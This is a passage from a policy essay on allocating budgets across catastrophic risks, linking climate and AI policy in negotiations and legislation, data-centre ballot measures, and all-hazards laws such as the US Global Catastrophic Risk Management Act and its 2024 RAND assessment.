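Money should go first to the risk with the lowest s/a, the ratio of baseline survival to responsiveness. A risk deserves more money if it is more dangerous or if money does more to reduce it. If k risks receive money and their average ratio is c, the best share for each of them is

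v = 1/k + c − s/a

To find k, the government starts by including every risk. If the risk with the highest ratio would get a zero or negative share, the government drops it and recalculates.

Elga and colleagues illustrate the idea with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the second to 80% gives a 3.2% chance (4% × 80%). The five-point improvement helps more because it more than doubles the lower chance, while the 40-point improvement only doubles the higher one.

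How a government splits its budget between risks can matter a great deal when the risks are large. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 20% and 60%, and spending the whole budget on either one would raise its chance by 30 percentage points. The government should spend everything on the first, which would make the chance of surviving both 30%, compared with about 26% if it split the money evenly.

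With smaller risks, the formula's advantage over an even split almost disappears. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 92%, and spending the whole budget on either risk would raise its survival chance by four points. Dividing each chance by four gives ratios of 22.5 and 23, so the formula gives 75% of the money to the first risk and 25% to the second. Both chances rise to 93%, and the chance of surviving both is 86.49%, compared with 86.48% under an even split.

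Elga accepted this point in an exchange with Vasco Grilo on the Effective Altruism Forum. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first chance raises the chance of surviving both only 10% more than an equal improvement in the second would. Grilo argued that when every risk is at most 10%, a government can simply add up the reductions and fund whatever reduces risk most per dollar.

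That still requires comparing the risks. Suppose the whole budget would raise the 92% chance by only one point instead of four. An even split now gives an 85.1% chance of surviving both, while spending everything on the first risk gives 86.5%. For small risks, finding out which risk the money reduces most matters much more than adjusting for how the risks combine.

Whether a risk is small also depends on the period considered. A 0.5% yearly chance of extinction looks minor, but it leaves about a 61% chance of surviving a century. A government may therefore need the full formula when deciding on permanent protection, even if it can ignore the formula for this year's budget.

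The survival model and the consumption model also differ on how one unsolved danger affects the value of tackling another. In the consumption model, an AI catastrophe would make people poorer, so the threat of one makes flood defences more valuable, because the survivors could less easily afford flood damage. The defences become less valuable in the survival model, where the catastrophe would kill everyone and there may be nobody left to protect. A 10% chance of extinction would reduce the defences' expected benefit after the possible extinction date by 10%, which would rarely change whether they are worth building.

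### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people divide money well, using answers from 2,072 American adults who had passed an attention check. Participants imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent risks to humanity. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that likelihood. They then divided the money with the goal of minimising the chance that any of the three would happen.

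Participants spread the money too evenly. The measure of evenness runs from 0, when all the money goes to one risk, to about 1.10, when the shares are equal. The best plans averaged 0.83, and the participants' plans averaged 1.03. Averaging may exaggerate the difference, since two people who each put everything on a different risk look like an even split when combined.

Participants also gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to both the participants' answers and the best plans. In the first experiment, participants gave responsiveness about 80% of the weight it had in the best plans, but gave the baseline chance of survival only about 27%.

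Two groups received clearer wording, but neither did better. The first read about increases in the chance of survival instead of reductions in the chance of disaster. The second also saw how many times higher each chance of survival would be if the whole budget went to that risk, which is almost the ratio they needed. In the second group, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

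Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk. The committee with 300 million would then choose between three or four ways of dividing the whole sum instead of comparing the flood, pandemic and AI bids separately. The researchers did not test this approach.

Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that the labels would be enough. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) ran nine experiments with 3,653 people in total and found that people tend to favour the weakest point too much. In the first, participants won a bonus only if two independent events both happened, such as one with a 20% chance and one with a 40% chance. They could raise one of the chances by doing a tedious typing task. When the effect on the overall chance of winning was the same, 59% did the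 task to raise the lower chance and 49% did it to raise the higher one. The preference persisted in another experiment that displayed the overall chance, much as Elga and colleagues propose.

The two sets of results may differ because participants were given different tasks. People who divide a sum between three risks may feel each should get something, while people who consider one improvement at a time may focus on the biggest obstacle. If so, the same official could neglect the worst risk in a budget meeting and overvalue it when approving a single project.

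*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a third experiment, with smaller risks. In each of 100 rounds, participants faced a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing all their earnings and being unable to earn more. They could pay to halve the risk. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, which agrees with Elga and colleagues.

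Policymakers might do better, since Toma and Bell found that federal employees were somewhat more sensitive to a programme's impact than the public was. But Lewis and colleagues found their bias in a sample of managers, and Elga and colleagues say their study needs repeating with policymakers. Spreading money evenly may also be sensible outside the laboratory, because the first million dollars spent on a risk usually achieves more than the tenth. In the experiment, participants were told that every dollar spent on a risk would help equally.

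### When the probabilities are guesses

Both models require numbers that nobody has for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated several existential risks in *The Precipice* but warned that his estimates were meant to show only the right order of magnitude, according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. An estimate of 10% might therefore stand for anything from about 3% to 30%.

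Errors in estimating baseline risk can lead a government to choose a plan very different from the best one, yet do little harm. Suppose a government splits its money 75:25 between two risks because it puts the chances of surviving them at 90% and 92%. If the first chance is actually 94%, the best split is 25:75, but the government's plan still gives a 90.21% chance of surviving both risks, compared with 90.25% under the best plan.

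Errors about what money can achieve matter much more than errors about the size of a risk. Suppose the chance of surviving the first risk really is 90%, but spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance by only one point instead of four. The 75:25 split gives an 84.4% chance of surviving both risks, while spending everything on the second would give 86.4%. A government that is unsure about AI should therefore worry more about whether its testing programme works than about whether the danger is 6% or 10%.

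Martin and Pindyck recommend running their model with a range of values to find which unknowns affect the choice, then researching those further. For AI, a small trial of a testing programme could be worth funding for its research value alone, even if the committee was not yet ready to give it a large share of the budget.

### If AI worsens or eases climate risk

Climate change and AI could plausibly affect each other, although the calculations so far have assumed that a change in one risk does not affect the others. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change increasing international tensions, which then trigger a race to develop AI. In that case, cutting emissions would also reduce AI risk, and judging a climate programme only by its effect on the climate would understate its value.

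AI could help or harm the climate. Data centres use a lot of electricity, but AI might also speed up clean energy research. Suppose a government is considering a delay to powerful new models that would raise the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 90% to 94%. Without the delay, the chance of avoiding a climate catastrophe is 92%, so the chance of avoiding both is 82.8%.

| How AI affects climate risk | Chance of avoiding a climate catastrophe after the delay | Chance of avoiding both after the delay |
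|---|---|---|
| Worsens it | 93% | 87.4% |
| No effect | 92% | 86.5% |
| Eases it slightly | 91% | 85.5% |
| Eases it a lot | 88% | 82.7% |

If AI worsens climate risk, delaying AI reduces both dangers and is worth more than an AI ministry would estimate alone. If AI eases climate risk, the delay raises that risk in a way the ministry would miss, and it does more harm than good once the increase reaches about four points.

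These numbers are invented, but they show how much connections can matter. A one-point effect on climate risk changes the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by nearly a point. With similar risks, splitting the budget optimally instead of evenly raised that chance by only a hundredth of a point.

The table also leaves out any other benefits of AI. The EA Forum's *total existential risk* points out that a measure that counts only the chance of catastrophe penalises a dangerous technology that could also help humanity achieve much more. The government could avoid some of the trade-off with a different policy, such as testing models for dangerous abilities without delaying the ones that energy researchers use.

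A policy that reduces two risks can save money because society pays for it only once. Martin and Pindyck give the example of a measure against nuclear terrorism that also prevents bioterrorism. Their model can treat the two as a single catastrophe. In the case of one large and two smaller catastrophes, averting both smaller ones separately gave a V of 1.41. If one policy averted both for the price of one, V would rise to 1.76. Safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons might be a real example, since they reduce both AI risk and pandemic risk.

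### When nobody controls the whole budget

Both models assume a single decision-maker, but separate departments usually control the money for climate and AI. How much separate budgets lower the overall chance of survival depends on the case. Suppose two ministries each receive half the money and spend it on their own risk. If the chances of surviving the two risks are 90% and 92% and respond equally to spending, the overall chance is only a hundredth of a percentage point lower than under the best joint plan. If spending raises the second chance by one point instead of four, the gap is about 1.4 points. With survival chances of 20% and 60%, the gap is almost four points.

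When risks are small and independent, a common standard could replace most joint planning. The finance ministry could ask every unit how much each extra 10 million would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, then fund proposals in order of effectiveness until the money ran out. Climate and AI specialists would still run their own programmes, without needing to understand each other's work. This approach would fail if a climate measure changed AI risk, because neither unit would have a reason to report its effect on the other's risk.

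No finance ministry can divide a budget among catastrophic risks for the whole world, and governments may free-ride on each other's spending. *Stage 1 Registered Report: Collective Decision-Making Under Extinction Risk* proposes an experiment that compares people who face an extinction risk alone with groups who face it in a public goods game, where each member can leave the others to pay. If the groups take more risk than the individuals, better information about how to divide a budget will not be enough, because governments may not contribute the money.

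## Joining issues in one negotiation, law or spending package

Two governments that would each reject a climate agreement or an AI agreement on its own may still accept the two together. Political scientists use the term "issue linkage" for negotiating two or more issues together, so that agreement on one depends on agreement on the others. Legislatures do much the same when they combine several programmes in one bill.

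### How a joint deal passes or breaks

Suppose country A has a low-lying coast and leads the world in AI, while country B burns a lot of coal and wants access to A's models. A climate deal would require both to cut emissions. An AI deal would give B's hospitals and companies access to A's models and commit both countries to the same safety tests. The table shows what each country would gain or lose compared with no deal.

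| Deal | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Climate alone | +5 | −2 |
| AI alone | −3 | +4 |
| Climate and AI | +2 | +2 |
| Climate, AI and limits on military AI | −1 | +3 |

B would reject the climate deal on its own and A would reject the AI deal on its own, but both gain from signing the two together. A could instead pay B three units to accept the climate deal alone, leaving A with +2 and B with +1. Linking the deals produces a larger combined gain in this example because B gains more from access to the models than A loses by providing it.

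If B then insists on limits to military AI, which would leave B one unit better off and A three units worse off, A's total falls to −1. A therefore rejects a package that both countries would have accepted without those limits.

Joining two issues can also defeat a deal by adding opponents. Suppose A's parliament has 100 members and must approve the two-part version. Thirty will vote against anything that cuts emissions, and 25 others object to sharing AI models. Neither group could block the deal alone, but together they defeat it by 55 votes to 45. If ten of the 25 represent flooded towns and care more about the climate than about AI, they vote for the deal and it passes by 55 votes to 45.

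*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examined how negotiators add and subtract issues and parties. Adding an issue can create deals that every party prefers to no deal, as in the table, but Sebenius showed that it can also leave fewer such deals, or none. Sometimes it only lets a powerful party extract more from a weaker one. Larger packages also take more time and information to negotiate, and their parts may interact in unforeseen ways.

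### What makes linkage work between countries

Linkage may also reduce free-riding. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, explain that negotiators can tie a public good to a club good, a benefit that members can deny to outsiders. A stable climate benefits every country, whether or not it cuts emissions, but the countries that control advanced AI chips could in principle sell them only to countries that do.

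Such a scheme would be hard to arrange. *Effective climate clubs require ambition, leverage, and insulation* models a similar scheme that uses trade penalties, and finds that members need both ambitious climate policies and export leverage over laggards, among other demanding conditions. With AI chips, the government with the most leverage lacks the climate ambition. The United States has by far the most computing power, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025. The European Union has strict climate laws but much less leverage over AI.

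Governments may also link issues before they understand how the issues are related. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) argued that governments redefine and link issues as their knowledge and objectives change. He considered the UN negotiations on the law of the sea a "premature" package, because all its subjects had in common was being "on or under the water". A blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), quotes this passage and rejects it as completely wrong.

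The convention's history gives each side some support. Governments adopted it in 1982, so the package did not prevent agreement. But the United States, which has never joined, and several other industrialised countries objected to its deep-sea mining rules. The convention took effect only in 1994, the year governments rewrote those rules.

Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, tested linkage in farm trade, where agreement was unusually difficult. Davis collected American negotiations with Japan and Europe from 1970 to 1999, treating each product as a separate case, and scored how firmly each negotiation tied farming to industry or services. Talks about farming alone scored 0. The top score of 3 went mainly to the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, in which governments had to accept or reject the whole package. Davis then classed each outcome as no, minor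 or major opening of the market.

In 153 Japanese cases, moving from no linkage between issues to the firmest linkage raised the estimated chance of a major market opening by about 70 percentage points, give or take 11. The most severe American threats raised it by 38 points. Firm linkage also made market opening more likely in Europe.

Davis attributes the effect to domestic lobbying. Japanese exporters had little reason to oppose rice farmers until the exporters' own access to foreign markets depended on it. In December 1991 the head of the world trade body proposed concluding the talks on all sectors together, and Japan's exporters immediately backed the plan and urged their government to be more flexible on farming. Japan agreed to end its ban on rice imports in 1993. At an Asia-Pacific meeting in 1998, where participation was more voluntary, businesses stayed largely silent and Japan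 refused even a small concession on fish.

The 70-point estimate may be too high, because products in the same trade round are not independent tests and anything else unusual about the Uruguay Round could account for part of the difference. But the change in what exporters lobbied for fits Davis's explanation well. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, adds that institutions help by making the link between issues credible.

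Military alliances provide another test, which includes failed negotiations. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, estimated that between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the chance that European states would agree on an alliance by 36 percentage points. Historians may not have recorded every offer in failed talks, and allowing for this reduces the effect to 23 points at most. Poast later found that such offers lowered the chance of agreement between 1815 and 1859, before free-trade treaties became common in Europe. The result for 1815–1859 is especially uncertain because there were only 12 trade offers in the 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945. Still, it makes sense that linkage would fail if the other side did not want what was on offer.

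Supporters also need to believe that governments will enforce the part of a package they care about. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* tracks the positions of 32 environmental groups on American trade deals that included environmental rules between 2002 and 2023. Groups with extensive ties to international environmental bodies tended to support the deals, because these ties helped them detect violations and press for action. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth had good access to politicians, and the American government had promised to write seven environmental treaties into its trade deals, but both groups were still reluctant to endorse the agreement with Peru.

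### Which additions make a climate package popular?

Within a country, a government can try to offset the cost of one policy by adding others that voters like. In 2019, American advocates of a "Green New Deal" wanted to combine emission cuts with measures on jobs, housing and health care. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested the idea on 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019.

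Respondents saw three pairs of climate packages and chose the one they preferred in each. The researchers randomly varied each package's social programme, economic programme, carbon tax, cost to households, government spending and political sponsors. They could then estimate how much each element changed the chance that people would choose a package, all else equal.

| Element of the package | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) | Effect among Republicans |
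|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Fell |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Fell |
| Retraining for fossil-fuel workers | +6 | No clear change |
| Energy bills up $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 | Fell |
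| Energy bills up $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 | Fell |

If these effects are additive, a job guarantee would offset the support lost to the $35 rise in energy bills, and a job guarantee plus affordable housing would slightly more than offset the loss from the $55 rise. Government spending affected support less. A package costing $500 billion a year was 9 points less popular than one costing $100 billion.

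In a second experiment, Bergquist and colleagues varied the climate measures. Requiring low-carbon electricity raised support by 10 or 11 points. Closing coal plants by 2030 raised support by 9 points among Democrats and lowered it by about as much among Republicans. Phasing out petrol cars lowered support in both parties.

Respondents had to choose one package from each pair even if they disliked both, so the results do not show that a majority would support any of the packages. People may also react differently to a long bill than to these packages. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* found that complexity can draw people's attention to the costly parts, although combining popular and unpopular measures can still raise support.

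The successful additions offered many households something they could use, such as a job or a cheaper home. Neither experiment included an addition like a team of AI testers.

### American climate law since 2021

A package that appeals to the public still needs the votes of particular legislators. In November 2021 the US House of Representatives passed a bill worth roughly $2 trillion that combined climate measures with childcare, paid leave and affordable housing. Democrats needed all 50 of their senators to vote for it, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused.

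The Inflation Reduction Act, which Manchin helped to negotiate in 2022, kept large tax credits for clean energy but dropped most of the social programmes, including affordable housing, one of the most popular additions in the experiment. It added a minimum tax on large companies and measures to lower drug prices. It also allowed new wind and solar leases on federal land only if the government kept offering oil and gas leases, a concession to fossil-fuel producers that helped win the deciding vote. The Senate passed the act by 51 votes to 50, without any Republican support.

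Supporters hoped that investment in Republican districts would protect the law. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to preserve the energy tax credits. That July, almost all of them voted for a tax and spending law that ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. The same law contained the tax cuts their party most wanted, and it largely spared credits for nuclear power and batteries. Opponents can therefore use packages to undo climate policy, though a separate climate law might have been just as vulnerable to a change of government.

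The House version of the 2025 bill would also have stopped states from enforcing many of their own AI laws for ten years. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, then passed the rest. Attaching a controversial measure to a bill that legislators badly want does little to protect the measure if they can vote to remove it.

### Why coordination across ministries fades

After a legislature passes a package, several ministries may have to work on it for decades. In *Beyond Subsystems* (2010), the political scientists Ashley Jochim and Peter May use the term "boundary-spanning policy regime" for arrangements that get several policy subsystems to work on a common problem. A strong regime needs a purpose that people in each field accept, institutions that direct attention and money towards it, and interest groups willing to defend it.

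After the attacks of September 2001, Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but little else united American homeland security policy. May, Jochim and Joshua Sapotichne called the regime "anemic" in *Constructing Homeland Security* (2011). Agencies that dealt with hurricanes, borders and terrorism did not share a clear idea of their common task, and few outside groups had a stake in homeland security as a whole.

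Coordination often fades once the crisis that prompted it has passed or the leader who demanded it has left. Ministries still have their own budgets and responsibilities, and officials seldom get much credit for solving another ministry's problem. In a joint climate and AI programme, energy officials would still take the blame for blackouts and technology officials for slow growth. Perhaps nobody would defend the effort to coordinate the two, since environmental groups would defend the climate work and AI safety groups the AI work.

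### Data centres

Climate and AI policy overlap mainly in decisions about data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and that their use would more than double by 2030. Companies build many of them close together, so they can strain a local grid even when their share of global demand is small. Many also use large amounts of water for cooling.

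On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, proposing various restrictions on construction, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026).

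These are mostly immediate, local concerns. Energy bills also had the largest effect in the experiment by Bergquist and colleagues, reducing support for climate packages. In the 2026 votes, concern about bills worked against AI companies.

A resident worried about bills, a climate campaigner and someone who fears advanced AI can all vote against a data centre, though they want different things. If the company promises to build its own gas plant, that may satisfy the resident but not the climate campaigner. Promising solar power instead may satisfy both, but it would not make the models trained there any less dangerous.

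The votes are also only a rough guide to national opinion, because such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, with little effect on total emissions or AI safety.

### Sustainable and planet-centred AI

International efforts to link AI and climate change have also focused on AI's environmental footprint. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. Its first members included 11 countries and 37 technology companies. The coalition promotes more efficient AI systems and better ways to measure AI's environmental impact. Membership is voluntary and does not oblige a company to cut its emissions or test its models for dangerous abilities.

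Britain's position at the summit shows why a narrow agreement can be easier to accept. Britain and the United States declined to sign the main declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, but it signed a separate agreement on sustainability.

The International Energy Agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035. Some of that reduction could disappear if people respond to greater efficiency by consuming more (a rebound effect).

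Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of self-driving cars. By one estimate, automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average, but people travel more when travel becomes easier. Estimates of the increase in household mileage range from 2% to 47%. Once manufacturing, extra travel and infrastructure are included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than electric cars with human drivers.

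Pérez-Ortiz, a researcher at University College London, proposes "planet-centered AI". Developers would treat the limits of ecosystems as design constraints from the start and judge a system by its long-term effects on society and nature together. How closely they examine a system would depend on the problem it addresses. They could follow ordinary practice for software that coordinates turbines on a wind farm, because its goal is clear. A system for monitoring wildlife might change how people use land or how officials enforce the law, so it would need a wider assessment.

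The proposal responds to gaps in AI ethics guidelines and research. By the counts Pérez-Ortiz cites, only 16% to 26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address the environment or non-human life. Pérez-Ortiz also argues that AI research has no widely shared agenda, so researchers tend to choose problems with easily available data.

In Jochim and May's terms, planet-centred AI could provide a shared purpose but would still need institutions and committed supporters. It would also need a way to measure success. Pérez-Ortiz predicts that AI systems built without regard to their wider consequences are more likely to worsen systemic instability than to reduce it, and calls this prediction falsifiable. Testing it would require agreement on how to measure that instability.

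### When would linking climate and AI help?

Countries could make a deal like the one in the payoff table. Governments ranked help with AI skills and computing first in the UN consultations of 2026, and some might accept emission cuts or common safety tests in return. Each side would give up something it values less for something it values more, so they would not need to share a concern for the distant future.

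The existing UN forums are poorly suited to such a trade. Climate negotiators meet under a treaty and AI officials meet in a separate dialogue without one, so neither group can make agreement on its own subject depend on agreement on the other. Enforcement would also be uneven, because other countries can estimate B's emissions from its fuel use but would find it much harder to check whether A had tested its most advanced models properly.

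When a country combines two causes in one bill, it matters which is added to which. In the imaginary government, the AI unit wants 40 million and the climate unit wants 400 million for flood defences. A legislator from a flooded town would probably not reject the flood bill because it also paid for AI testers. But adding flood defences to an AI bill would make a cheap measure expensive, giving everyone who objected to the cost a reason to oppose the testers.

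Adding emission cuts to an AI bill could be riskier still, because the bill could lose Republican votes in American states and draw opposition from fossil-fuel companies. Climate advocates could also lose if AI developers that had stayed out of climate politics began to oppose them.

A state could link issues more narrowly through a data-centre permit. It could promise faster approval to companies that pay for new clean power, protect households from higher bills and report serious AI incidents, and withdraw the permit if a company broke its promises. If a company threatened to build elsewhere, the state would probably drop the incident-reporting requirement first, because few of the residents who voted against data centres in 2026 were asking for incident reports.

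## What happened where governments grouped catastrophic risks together

Governments can also group risks without striking a bargain, by using one law, assessment or office to cover many dangers. Emergency planners call this an all-hazards approach. A city that follows it has one control room and one evacuation plan for floods, chemical spills and terrorist attacks, with extra instructions for each.

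### The case for planning across all hazards

Governments neglect different catastrophic risks for some of the same reasons, according to Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge. Long delays and shared benefits discourage prevention in general. Most of these catastrophes have also never happened, so officials have no experience to show them the need to prepare, and much of the technical expertise is outside government. Nathan and Hyams argued that if the causes are shared, one reform could help with several risks. An example is a body with a legal duty to look 30 years ahead.

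Preparations for different disasters also overlap, because survivors need water, food, power and communications whatever the cause. Suppose a stockpile costs 50 million a year and would prevent 1 billion in losses whenever there was a major flood, a pandemic or an attack on the electricity grid. If each disaster has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, the stockpile is worth 20 million a year to each of the three units responsible, so none of them would buy it alone. A government that considered all three risks at once would buy it, because its total value is 60 million a year.

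Risks can also make each other worse. Beard and Kemp argue in *Existential Change* (2024) that 3°C of warming could be manageable in a world with good adaptation technology, international cooperation and trusted institutions, but catastrophic in a world of conflict and mass-produced autonomous weapons. The response to one risk can create another. Some researchers have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for a long time, temperatures could rise very quickly. A climate ministry that assessed this proposal alone might overlook that danger.

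The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) argues that governments cannot deal with human-made risks in "isolated silos". Its main example of uneven treatment compares asteroids with the climate. In January 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Because this was above an agreed threshold of 1%, the UN's space office notified every member state, and a group of 20 space agencies reviewed the data. The estimate peaked at 3.1% and fell to 0.004% by late February. The foundation points out that no comparable system exists for climate tipping points such as the collapse of a major Atlantic current, which it considers far more likely than an asteroid impact.

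The comparison with asteroids is a good argument for setting a threshold for tipping points and making someone responsible for them. It is a weak argument against silos, because the asteroid system is itself a silo in which specialists track one hazard, express it as one number and pass it to one group of agencies. That number also settles quickly as telescopes collect more data, whereas an estimate for an ocean current would not. Covering every risk in one place is also hard. The five main chapters of the foundation's own report discuss AI only in military decision-making, and none is about pandemics.

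### The case against

When many departments share responsibility for a danger, none may feel responsible for it. Voters can blame an energy minister for a blackout, but it is much less clear whom they should blame for poor management of catastrophic risk in general.

Different risks also need different remedies. In a 2024 assessment for the US government, researchers at the research institute RAND list ways to make catastrophes less likely: deflecting asteroids, reducing international tensions and the number of nuclear weapons, cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and developing safer AI systems. They know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting. The remedies overlap mostly in what is done after a disaster, such as evacuating people and distributing food. The researchers list no response or recovery measures for AI because they consider the possible disasters too uncertain.

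An all-hazards approach is therefore better suited to surviving catastrophes than to preventing them. This limits its use for climate change and AI, where advocates mostly want prevention.

One risk can also dominate the group. FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, when the government was preoccupied with terrorism. After Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans in 2005, critics argued that this preoccupation had weakened preparation for natural disasters. AI could dominate in a similar way. Around a quarter of academic publications on global catastrophic risk each year focus on AI, while ecosystem collapse gets comparatively little attention.

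Beard and Kemp warn that fear of a global catastrophe can lead governments to abuse emergency powers, and that the response may do more harm than the catastrophe would have. An office that could declare an emergency over any of a dozen risks would have more opportunities to do so than one that dealt only with floods.

### The American act of 2022

U.S. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and Congress passed a version of it that December as part of a defence bill. The senators had proposed an interagency committee to assess the risks, but the final law made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA responsible for coordinating the assessment. It gave the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

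The two officials asked a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security to carry out the assessment. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six hazards in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They searched databases for unclassified research on each hazard, summarised what was known about its likelihood and consequences, and judged whether the risk would change over the next decade.

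| Hazard | Estimated likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet with global effects | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, less clear when, where or with what global effects |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely, more than 4°C less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
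| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics becoming more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to more than 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Researchers can estimate and compare the probabilities of the natural hazards. The estimated chance of a supervolcano erupting in the next 30 years is about 0.2%, and that of an asteroid impact with global effects is about 0.0003%. But nobody can estimate the probability of nuclear war or an AI catastrophe with any confidence. Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities and mainly reported whether each risk was rising or falling. They found that the risks from asteroids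 and supervolcanoes should stay the same or fall over the next decade, while the other four appear to be rising, although they could not say by how much for AI.

Warming of 2°C was judged to be catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the whole world. Counting only global catastrophes is a narrower standard than most climate policy uses. Warming that ruined the economies of several countries would justify a large climate programme, yet it might not count as a global catastrophe. Grouping climate change with other catastrophic risks could therefore make it look less urgent than when officials consider it alone.

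Willis and colleagues thought AI would mainly amplify other dangers. A faulty AI system could persuade a leader that a nuclear attack was under way, or AI could help someone design a dangerous virus. AI could speed up deforestation if its operators told it to maximise farm output without valuing forests, but it could also help people make better environmental decisions. Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humans within the next 30 years and described such scenarios as thought exercises.

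That judgement has been harder to defend since the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in makes the danger of a takeover less hypothetical, though it does not show that one is likely.

The assessment also recommended that governments plan for a risk when there is adequate evidence about it and fund research when there is not. This is sensible for supervolcanoes, because the hazard will be much the same after ten years of study, but with AI, officials could still be researching one generation of systems when companies release the next. A shared standard of evidence can therefore unintentionally put the newest risk at a disadvantage.

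The timetable also suits asteroids much better than AI, because the law requires a new report only every ten years. The next is due in December 2033.

### What followed the American assessment

As well as a report, the law requires the Secretary to add an annex to the federal government's emergency plans, setting out how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces can provide little help. This is a fully all-hazards approach, because the plan is based on the damage and could apply to a nuclear war, a supervolcano or an AI-enabled cyberattack.

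The law's deadlines make it easy to delay the annex. FEMA must hold an exercise to test the strategy within a year of officials adding the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the law sets no date for the annex, so neither deadline starts until officials finish it.

By December 2026 there was no clear public sign of the annex or the exercise. FEMA withholds some plans because they contain sensitive information, so officials may have done the work without announcing it. The publicly listed annexes include separate ones for power outages, biological incidents, nuclear and radiological incidents, chemical and oil spills, and threats to food and agriculture.

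FEMA began a large national exercise in April 2026 that simulates terrorists using cyberattacks to damage critical infrastructure. It will end in 2027. Legis1, a political news service, reports that a law passed after Hurricane Katrina requires such an exercise at least every two years, so the current one is not evidence that officials are carrying out the 2022 act. FEMA does not publish the results. The energy and health departments also run large exercises and don't have to coordinate them with FEMA's.

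Meanwhile, on the fourth day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump called for FEMA, the agency at the centre of the law, to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). He set up a council to review the agency and, at about the same time, dismissed every member of an existing council that Congress had created to advise FEMA. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) records that the new council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. A House committee passed a bill to overhaul disaster management in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026, according to Davidson's *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (2026).

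The law also lists the head of the US Agency for International Development among the officials to consult, although the Trump administration closed most of that agency in 2025.

Some advocates still want a joint approach. A 2026 bill would amend the National Security Act of 1947 to create a lasting, coordinated federal approach to national resilience, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Endorsement of the National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security (NCARS)* (2026). The bill might avoid one weakness of the 2022 act if it gave the work to officials close to the president rather than to an agency whose future is in doubt.

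The act's clearest results so far are two official definitions and one study. Its provisions on assessment and planning provide no money to reduce any of the six risks. Climate rules, AI policy and the nuclear arsenal stayed with the departments that already controlled them.

### The United Nations: from *Our Common Agenda* to the Pact for the Future

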